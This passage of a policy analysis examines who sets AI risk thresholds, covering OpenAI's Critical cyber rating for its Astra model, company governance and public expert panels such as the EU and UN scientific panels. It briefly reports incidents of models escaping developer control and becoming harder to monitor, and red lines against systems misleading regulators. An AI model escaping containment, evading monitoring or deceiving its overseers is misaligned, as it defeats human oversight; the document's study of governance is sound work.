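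A pilot that OpenAI announced in November 2026 gives outsiders closer access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The pilot has rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure, cool-off periods and dispute resolution. The assessors' findings could well influence whether OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient, but their stated task is to evaluate models and safeguards, not to decide how much risk the company should accept.

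The table compares the two companies' procedures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a model | Internal subject experts | Safety Advisory Group, using internal test reports |
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee |
| The board's role in that decision | Hears afterwards, but must approve, with the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | A committee can review it, and the board can reverse it |
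| Who approves changes to thresholds | Board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive or a designee, after the group's recommendation |
| Outside opinion | Usual, but compulsory only in narrow circumstances | Optional |

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also kept approval inside the company. When a model came close to a threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would approve the response plan. METR found that companies' policies commonly include some form of internal and external oversight, though approaches differ.

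### The "Critical" rating for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold, Critical, for the first time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments.

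OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

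The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It ended up working out many of them while developing Astra. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the requirement depends on when the new safeguards counted as specified, and the framework also leaves that judgment to the company.

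OpenAI concluded on September 1 that its safeguards were sufficient to release Astra, and it released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In less than four weeks, the company had decided that Astra was over the threshold, determined what safeguards this required, and judged that it had met the requirement. Its August and September announcements about the rating do not include the experts' names, their employers or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

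The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later provided an outside check. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that Astra and a newer version had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, never succeeded. The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models.

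The test result is good evidence that OpenAI's insiders judged Astra's capability correctly, although the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models' safeguards were also off, so the result can't show whether those safeguards justified the release three months earlier.

### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

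OpenAI had already decided that it needed a broader framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, promised to revise the Preparedness Framework and involve external organisations as the approach developed. It did not name these organisations or mention giving them any power over the result.

The company's later announcements add more points at which someone must make a judgment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model's successful actions). The documentation should ideally be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are under control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before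 a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. The second review could catch a danger that the first missed, but it will add less protection than it appears to if the same people, or people with the same assumptions, conduct both.

The staff who prepare the evidence may also have changed. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an August entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary of a news report, so it deserves some caution. The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body whose membership may not have changed, but the people who choose the tests and write up the results influence what any advisory group can conclude.

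### Different wording for cyber thresholds

Companies differ widely in how they define a dangerous level of hacking ability. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. Its Critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Anterola and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind defines its threshold by added harm.

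Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", though never as a formal category, and version 3.0 removed the reference in February 2026. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may now consider cyber risks unlikely to be catastrophic. A model with Astra's abilities would cross OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. Whether it would cross Google DeepMind's would depend on how much harm that company's experts expected.

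These differences might reflect who wrote the policies, but there are several other explanations. One is that the companies define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Two groups of experts could expect the same damage from cyberattacks, but only the group with the lower threshold for catastrophe would include them in its policy.

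The purpose of a document also affects its contents. Anthropic handles legal requirements, including California's rules on catastrophic risk, in separate compliance frameworks, so leaving cyberattacks out of one policy does not mean the company ignores them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion because it doesn't meet the company's criteria for severe harm, but the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators includes harmful manipulation. Legal requirements are a more likely reason for that difference than a change in the company's experts.

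The severity figures support the same conclusion. The document for regulators covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's figures, but its highest cyber tier repeats the framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived its capability levels from amounts of harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, such different amounts would probably have led to different levels. The company seems instead to have used the same capability descriptions for both amounts.

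Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which capabilities to track, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Similar wording at two companies is therefore weak evidence that two groups of experts reached the same view independently.

Membership would be a more convincing explanation if a company's thresholds changed soon after its decision-makers did, while the evidence, the law and the competition stayed the same. Outsiders can't make that comparison without knowing who advised the company and when. Williams and Freund identify Holden Karnofsky as the leader of the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, but that isn't enough to tell how it would have turned out under someone else.

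### What outside graders criticise

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to a single numerical limit on the risk it will accept. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to weigh the two each time. OpenAI's leadership may accept the risk that remains if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work.

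The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), which grades AI companies, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. That would leave less to the judgment of whoever applies them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It accepts that this flexibility has a drawback, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Even with quantitative thresholds, experts would probably disagree widely about whether a model's risk exceeded them.

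The Future of Life Institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would turn the group's advice into a veto, so its composition would matter much more. But if the chief executive still appointed the members and the chair every year, the group might avoid decisions that leadership strongly opposed. For the change to have much effect, OpenAI would probably also have to give members longer terms or let the board appoint them.

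Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic's reporting because the company sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and because independent review is compulsory only under narrow conditions. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. They also propose that Anthropic require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

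### Insiders and outsiders

Company employees can test a model long before anyone else sees it. They also know how the tests work, which matters because a poorly run test can make a model look less capable than it is. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. An outside panel that saw only the scores would have had little chance of noticing. But insiders had made the mistake, and an outside panel with full access might have caught it sooner.

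Insiders can also act faster. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, while Anthropic's outside reviewers would have 30 days to comment. But the need for speed mostly justifies letting insiders restrict a model. A decision to lift the restrictions can usually wait for outsiders, though this delays the release.

The main reason to distrust insiders is that crossing a threshold can delay their company's product and make it more expensive to develop. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite of its policy partly by saying that the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

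In the medical studies, committee members with financial ties to companies were slightly more likely to vote for a product. Everyone on an internal AI panel works for the company that wants to release the model, so nobody can compare members with and without ties. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that insiders will sometimes reach a conclusion that is expensive for their company, but it is only one case, and a Critical rating may also impress some customers.

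Employees may also share assumptions that have nothing to do with money. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Someone who rejects this argument is less likely to take a job there, so a panel of Anthropic employees would probably accept it more readily than a panel of outsiders, even if both panels estimated a model's risks identically. But outsiders can be persuaded too. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewritten policy but ended up largely agreeing with Anthropic's justification.

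Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than companies, eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Employees' access and technical knowledge help most in judging what a model can do, and outsiders can gain some of both if a company lets them in. They help less in predicting what attackers would do with the model, which governments often know more about, and they give employees no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

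## Who sets thresholds and red lines in public bodies

Public bodies have appointed many experts to advise them on advanced AI, but they have mostly left companies to choose their own thresholds. The numbers that appear in law usually determine which models or developers the law covers. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a number chosen by legislators. Experts have more influence over which dangers a company must set thresholds for, and over when a regulator examines a model more closely.

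The table compares seven groups that have set or influenced thresholds and red lines.

| Group | Selection | Members | Mandate | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission, after an open call | 60 experts | Advise on enforcing the AI Act and raise alerts | Questions put to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposed, General Assembly appointed | 40 experts | Assess evidence without prescribing policy | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
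| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominated advisers | More than 100 experts | Assess evidence without recommending policy | Second edition, February 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office chose the chairs, and participants registered | 13 chairs and vice-chairs, nearly 1,000 participants | Write rules that companies can sign | Final code, July 2025 |
| California working group | Governor chose three leaders | Mostly academics | Advise the state on frontier AI | Report, June 2025 |
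| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Organisers' invitation | Western and Chinese scientists | None from any government | Red lines, March 2024 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Signatories volunteered | More than 200 public figures | None from any government | Appeal, September 2025 |

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The Commission announced the panel on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members help the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enforce the rules on general-purpose models. They serve renewable two-year terms.

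The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets nationality quotas. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if enough qualified people apply. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. On the Commission's published list, they hold 49 of the 60 seats, one more than the minimum. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and seven countries have three.

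Members' institutional affiliations are less varied than their nationalities. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of one of its research centres joined the panel, and that they are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten affiliates of nine nationalities on the panel. One person belongs to both groups, so the two groups account for 14 of the 60 members. A nationality quota does not guarantee different assumptions, because members of different nationalities may have ties to the same institution, just as some IPCC authors had trained at the same universities.

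Most members work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The ten ELLIS affiliates include researchers at Oxford, Amsterdam, Linköping and Toronto. The panel's expertise includes testing what models can do, cyberattacks, misuse and measuring computing power. Members from outside computer science include the law professor Michèle Finck, the economist Jakub Growiec and the philosopher Judith Simon. Jassi Pannu and Cassidy Nelson specialise in biological risks.

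During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Past employment is allowed, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI, which gives the panel some inside knowledge.

The rule is harder to apply to people whose employers test models for companies. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Both organisations are taking part in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments. The regulation bars certain contracts between an expert and a provider but does not expressly mention contracts between a provider and the expert's employer. The Commission can consider such a connection when it assigns work, so it could keep an expert off a question about OpenAI without removing them from the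 panel.

Ties to advocacy groups get less attention than ties to AI providers. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) announced that one of its employees had joined the panel. The center is best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Members must declare any interest that could compromise their impartiality, which might include a tie like this, but only ties to AI providers can disqualify them outright. The panel's design therefore protects better against members who profit from a permissive threshold than against members who are already committed to a strict one. That may be the right priority, since the companies have far more money at stake, but it could affect the range of opinion on the panel.

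Before the appointments, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that the panel should favour specialists in advanced AI over generalists, because earlier European expert groups had been too far from the technology. It also argued that some industry ties were tolerable if enough other members had none. Such a panel would be better informed about AI capabilities, but people who specialise in the dangers of advanced AI may already worry about those dangers more than other experts do.

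### From an alert to a decision

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", but it can't set a threshold or take a model off the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk even if the developer used less computing power than the level at which the law presumes such risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks.

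An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of 60 members. Twenty members are enough to support a request for information from a company, although the AI Office can refuse to pass it on. The lower requirement lets a worried minority start an inquiry, and it makes sense because a needless request does much less harm than a needless alert.

But for much of the panel's work, the relevant group may be only three people. After consulting the chair, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. Replacing one of those three could change the advice much more than replacing one of the panel's 60 members. The AI Office also helps run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. The regulator therefore has considerable influence over which experts advise it on a given model, although members can limit that influence by preparing alerts on their own initiative.

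The panel's first urgent subject was loss of control. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which models had escaped their developers' control. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and whether models are becoming harder to monitor. The same day, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe's existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

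After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a subject of the October meeting.

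Questions like these can affect a threshold indirectly, because a regulator can't judge whether a company crossed a line without knowing what happened. But the panel is only six months old. At its second regular meeting, on November 23, members were still deciding what to work on in areas such as cyber risk and biological weapons. The panel hasn't yet issued enough alerts for researchers to compare them with its membership.

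A group's advice depends heavily on the question it is asked. The AI Office also has an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which discussed how Europe could build frontier AI and benefit from it, according to the European Commission. If the forum and the panel exchanged members, the forum would probably still recommend investment and the panel would still look for dangers.

### The UN's scientific panel

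The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists the criteria, which include expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. Governments' nominations also received "due consideration". No nationality may have more than two members. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, and China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

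The panel is also broader than the EU's because it accepts people from industry. Joëlle Barral has directed research at Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese has led AI research at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but a job at an AI company does not exclude them, whereas the EU panel's rule would exclude a current employee of Google DeepMind.

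This difference in membership suits the two panels' tasks. The EU panel can start a process that ends in an order to a company, so it would be awkward for that company's employees to vote. The UN panel can't regulate anyone. The General Assembly asked it for assessments that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and limited it to non-military uses of AI.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains no risk threshold, but it describes who sets the existing ones. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. Governments mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

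The panel may not prescribe policy, but it can still express strong opinions. It writes that AI agents require action and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and both statements come close to recommendations. The co-chairs went further in the United Nations (2026) press release for the report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said science can't guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and the journalist Maria Ressa called the risks "too high". Ressa's statement is a judgment about whether the risks are acceptable, although she was speaking for herself.

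The report reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The UN does not review the findings. The panel therefore has more freedom than IPCC authors, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The choice of members probably matters more too, because nobody outside the panel can block a sentence.

### Two reports on the same risks

The closest comparison is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Its writers, like the UN panel, do not recommend policies. The table compares the two reports' conclusions about three dangers.

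| Danger | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the abilities needed, but are improving in relevant areas | The risk grows as agents gain autonomy, and present oversight can't manage it adequately |
| Biological weapons | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that models would help novices | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood |
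| Cyberattacks | Attackers already use AI, and it is unclear whether attack or defence will benefit more | A new model found many unknown flaws in major software, and the balance depends partly on how defenders use AI |

The reports differ less on these dangers than the panels' very different memberships might suggest. The UN panel sounds more worried about loss of control, but the two statements are compatible because one is mainly about what current models can do, and the other about whether existing safeguards would be enough for more autonomous models.

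Timing explains some of the difference. The UN panel's account of cyber risk relies heavily on Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026, two months after the other report. On one test of reproducing known software flaws, the best models scored 83.1 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent a year earlier. The February report's panel would presumably have included these results too if it had been writing later. Bengio had already picked out the rapid rise of autonomous agents when asked at a session on the report in February what had changed since 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

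The reports probably give these dangers such different amounts of space because their mandates differ. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. The UN panel had to cover both opportunities and risks in seven domains, from agriculture to children's rights. It discusses biological weapons briefly, mainly in a list of gaps in the evidence, and considers their military aspects outside its mandate. A reader could easily mistake this brevity for a lack of concern.

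The influence of the panel's membership is easier to see in other parts of the UN report. To explain why language models produce falsehoods, the panel uses an argument and a diagram from an article co-written by one of its members, Bernhard Schölkopf. Its estimate that more than 1,000 neglected languages are ready for use in AI comes from a paper co-written by another member, Anna Korhonen, and its discussion of languages also cites work on African languages led by a third, Tuka Alhanai. Different members would probably have chosen different examples. Similarly, IPCC chapters that had specialists on Indigenous peoples among their authors generally covered Indigenous peoples more fully.

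The mandate partly explains even this. The General Assembly wanted members from developing countries and an account of AI's effects there, so any panel would have had to discuss neglected languages. The members may also have cited their own work because it was the best available.

### How the European Code of Practice changed

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI affects company thresholds more directly than either report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signing the Code gives them a recognised way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

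The AI Office divided the drafting among four working groups and appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine in Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part, including companies, academics, civil society groups and governments. They could comment on the drafts, which the chairs wrote. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

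The first draft, from November 2024, asked companies to sort risks into tiers of severity, including one for risks that would be intolerable without safeguards. This closely followed what companies had promised in Seoul. The final version, from July 2025, requires tiers to be measurable and normally defined by what a model can do. Companies can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the company's model has not yet reached, so that the company decides in advance what it would do next.

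The provisions therefore became more precise about the form of a threshold, but the company still decides where to set it. The Code does not specify how capable a model may be or how many expected deaths are acceptable. Two companies could set very different thresholds and both comply with the Code, if each could justify its own.

The list of dangers that need a threshold changed too. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess only four in every case. It moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and automated research was no longer a separate item on the main list. Civil society groups objected that this neglected fundamental rights. The final Code kept the four and required companies to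 look for others.

The groups' leadership stayed largely the same from the first draft to the third, so a change of chairs can't explain much of this. The chairs may have responded to companies, which wanted fewer obligations. They may also have followed the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, whereas much simpler systems can also discriminate. A group with more human rights lawyers might have read the definition more broadly, but no second group drafted a code from the same comments, so there is no direct comparison.

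Some of the chairs had well-known views. In a talk published as *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio called for stronger security measures to guard against losing control of AI and argued that rules should anticipate models one to three years ahead. His position might have made the safeguards stricter than they would have been with another chair in his place. But he was one of 13 chairs, and the drafts do not record who argued for each sentence.

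The Code also affects who applies a threshold inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the system works. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. A company could fill all these roles with its own employees, so separating them may not bring in different opinions.

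### California's working group

California's expert group had less control over the final text. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Most of their co-authors worked at universities, many at Stanford or Berkeley.

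The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished its report that June. It recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment, but did not endorse a particular bill. SB 53 adopted much of this advice but did not require outside assessment.

The group considered whether a law should use the size of a developer, the cost of training, the abilities of a model or the number of people it affects to determine which developers and models it covers. It favoured computing power as a first filter, ideally combined with other measures, and was sceptical of general measures of a developer's size. SB 53 uses both computing power and developer size, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserving the heaviest duties for developers above a revenue limit.

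The legislature accepted some of the experts' advice but departed from it on another point. It also halved the bill's casualty figure after the working group had finished. Different experts might have written a different report, but legislators would still have had to choose the casualty figure.

### Red lines and people who choose to sign

Red-line statements come from people who already agree that some uses or abilities of AI should be forbidden, so they are useful as proposals but are poor measures of expert opinion.

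At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, invited participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed a statement with five red lines. They ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek undue power, substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. The fifth red line covers systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross any of the other four.

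Even these fairly specific lines need further judgment. A company would have to decide how much help is "substantial", which is the same problem as choosing an uplift criterion. The statement is mainly useful for showing that some senior scientists in rival countries can agree on a list, though it can't show how many of their colleagues would.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, had a much larger and more varied group of signatories. They included more than 200 prominent people, among them Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers, and over 70 organisations. They urged governments to agree on red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. The appeal gives examples but leaves the final list to governments. This may have made it easier to sign, since people worried about autonomous weapons and people worried about self-improving AI could both support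 it.

The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the appeal and declined. Suppose 20,000 people are qualified to sign and only one in a hundred strongly supports a ban. The organisers could still collect 200 names, and the list would look unanimous because nobody signs to record disagreement. The same list could result if nearly everyone agreed but few had heard of the appeal. The Delphi study also relied partly on volunteers, but its results show that experts disagreed sharply.

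Governments have moved more slowly than the signatories asked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the EU had backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatory countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. A late-November issue described a renewed European push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections. A monitoring body could help detect that a model had crossed a red line, but governments would still have to agree on the red lines.

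### The same people in several groups

Many of these groups share members. Bengio sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report, chaired a working group for the Code of Practice and signed both red-line statements. He is the only person on both the EU and UN panels.

| Groups | People or organisations in common |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice and EU panel | Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard |
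| Code of Practice and California report | Rishi Bommasani, Anka Reuel |
| UN panel and Global Call | Bengio, who signed it, and Ressa, who announced it at the UN |
| EU panel and Delphi study | At least four panel members are among the study's authors |
| EU panel and UN panel | Bengio, and one German research institute |

The institute in the last row is the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which lists three people connected with it on the EU panel. Schölkopf, on the UN panel, is one of its directors. Anderljung also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* with Koessler and Schuett. Nicolas Moës, the EU panel's vice-chair, has led The Future Society, one of the three organisers of the Global Call. In November 2026, The Future Society and another of the organisers signed an open letter urging the EU to enforce the AI Act fully and verify what companies declare about their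 models.

A panel member who helped write the Code is partly judging their own work when they assess whether it is effective. This overlap is not improper. Few people know enough about frontier AI to advise a government, and those who do will get several invitations. Someone who helped write the Code may also be unusually good at spotting a company that is evading it.

Overlap also changes how much agreement between groups should count. Suppose two groups each have an 80 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the groups work independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 94 per cent. If the second group repeats the first group's answer, the chance stays at 80 per cent. If the second group follows the first half the time and otherwise works independently, the chance that they are right when they agree is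 about 86 per cent.

This can happen even when the groups share no members, because they can read the same documents. The United Nations report cites the International AI Safety Report at least seven times, including for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. It also repeats that report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or risk waiting until it is too late. A minister who reads both might think the two bodies reached this conclusion separately, when the United Nations body partly relied on the other's report.

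Shared sources are sometimes a good reason for agreement, since two groups that cite the same well-run experiment should reach similar conclusions about it. But they will also make the same mistake if the experiment is flawed. Agreement would be more convincing if the UN panel's members had tested models themselves or had written down their conclusions before reading the earlier report.

Disagreement between panels with overlapping membership can be more informative than agreement. If Bengio and several of his co-authors sat on two panels that placed the same threshold very differently, their shared views could not explain the gap, and it would make sense to look at the mandates, the other members or the evidence available at the time. No such case exists yet among these public bodies, because none of their expert groups has stated a numerical level of risk it considers acceptable.

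## What has been tried to make conclusions depend less on who sits

Medical bodies have tried for decades to stop a panel's conclusions from depending on who its members are. They have changed who may sit and vote, how much each vote counts and what the panel must publish. Researchers have often checked whether organisations followed these rules, but much less often whether the conclusions improved.

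### Mixed panels and quotas

A quota reserves seats for people with a certain characteristic, such as a profession or, on the EU's Scientific Panel, a nationality. This makes it harder for an organiser to exclude one side of an argument. *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, a study of guidelines from the peak of opioid prescribing, found signs of such "panel stacking" in six guidelines. Fewer than 10 per cent of their panel members had expertise in addiction.

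The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for trustworthy guidelines also call for a varied panel. *Screening for osteoporosis* checked guidelines against eight of these standards, and compliance was lowest, at 27 per cent, for the standard on panel composition. Most of the guidelines had not involved patients or the public.

Quotas don't remove the effect of composition, because someone has to choose the proportions. In the earlier illustration, a mixed panel of surgeons and neurologists approved an operation about twice as often when surgeons were in the majority. A published quota at least gives successive panels the same mix. That may not make the panels more accurate, since the mixed groups in the English experiment agreed with published research less often than the GP-only groups.

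A body setting AI thresholds would also have to identify the characteristic that divides experts' opinions. SaferAI balanced its two groups of cybersecurity experts by sector, but they still disagreed about whether hacking competitions predict real attacks. An organiser could ask candidates for their views on that question before choosing them, though people who want a seat might adjust their answers to get one.

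### Disclosure, recusal and limits on conflicted members

Seven of the Institute of Medicine's standards concern conflicts of interest. Prospective members should declare all relevant interests in writing, including intellectual ones. The panel should discuss these before it starts work, and each member should explain how a conflict could affect the recommendations. Members should give up investments in affected companies and any marketing or advisory roles with them. Where possible, nobody on the panel should have a conflict. If some members do, they should be a minority, and the chair should not be one of them.

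The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, says experts with conflicts of interest may discuss a topic they know well, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation (American College of Physicians, *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest*, 2015).

Few organisations have adopted the whole set. *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) examined 46 organisations that each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Thirty-six had a public conflict policy, and one policy met all seven standards. Thirty-three met the standard on disclosure, but only two required members to explain how a conflict might affect their work. Sixteen policies limited conflicted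 members to a minority, and 12 of those organisations broke the limit in at least one of the five guidelines checked. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 policies. All of them required disclosure, but only 35 covered what to do about a conflict once it was disclosed.

Recusal rules, which require members with a conflict of interest to abstain, are also easy to ignore. Neumann (2014), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, studied a 2011 conference at which 67 panel members used anonymous electronic votes to settle nine disputes about a guideline on blood clots. The organisers repeatedly told members not to vote where they had a conflict. Neumann later asked all the members how they had behaved and searched their publications for undeclared ties.

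Neumann found conflicted members present for eight of the disputes. Between 5 and 33 per cent of them abstained in each of seven disputes, and all 14 abstained in the eighth. During the eighth discussion, one person called out to a speaker, "You are conflicted", which may have encouraged the others to abstain. Neumann warns, though, that his search may have missed conflicts in that dispute.

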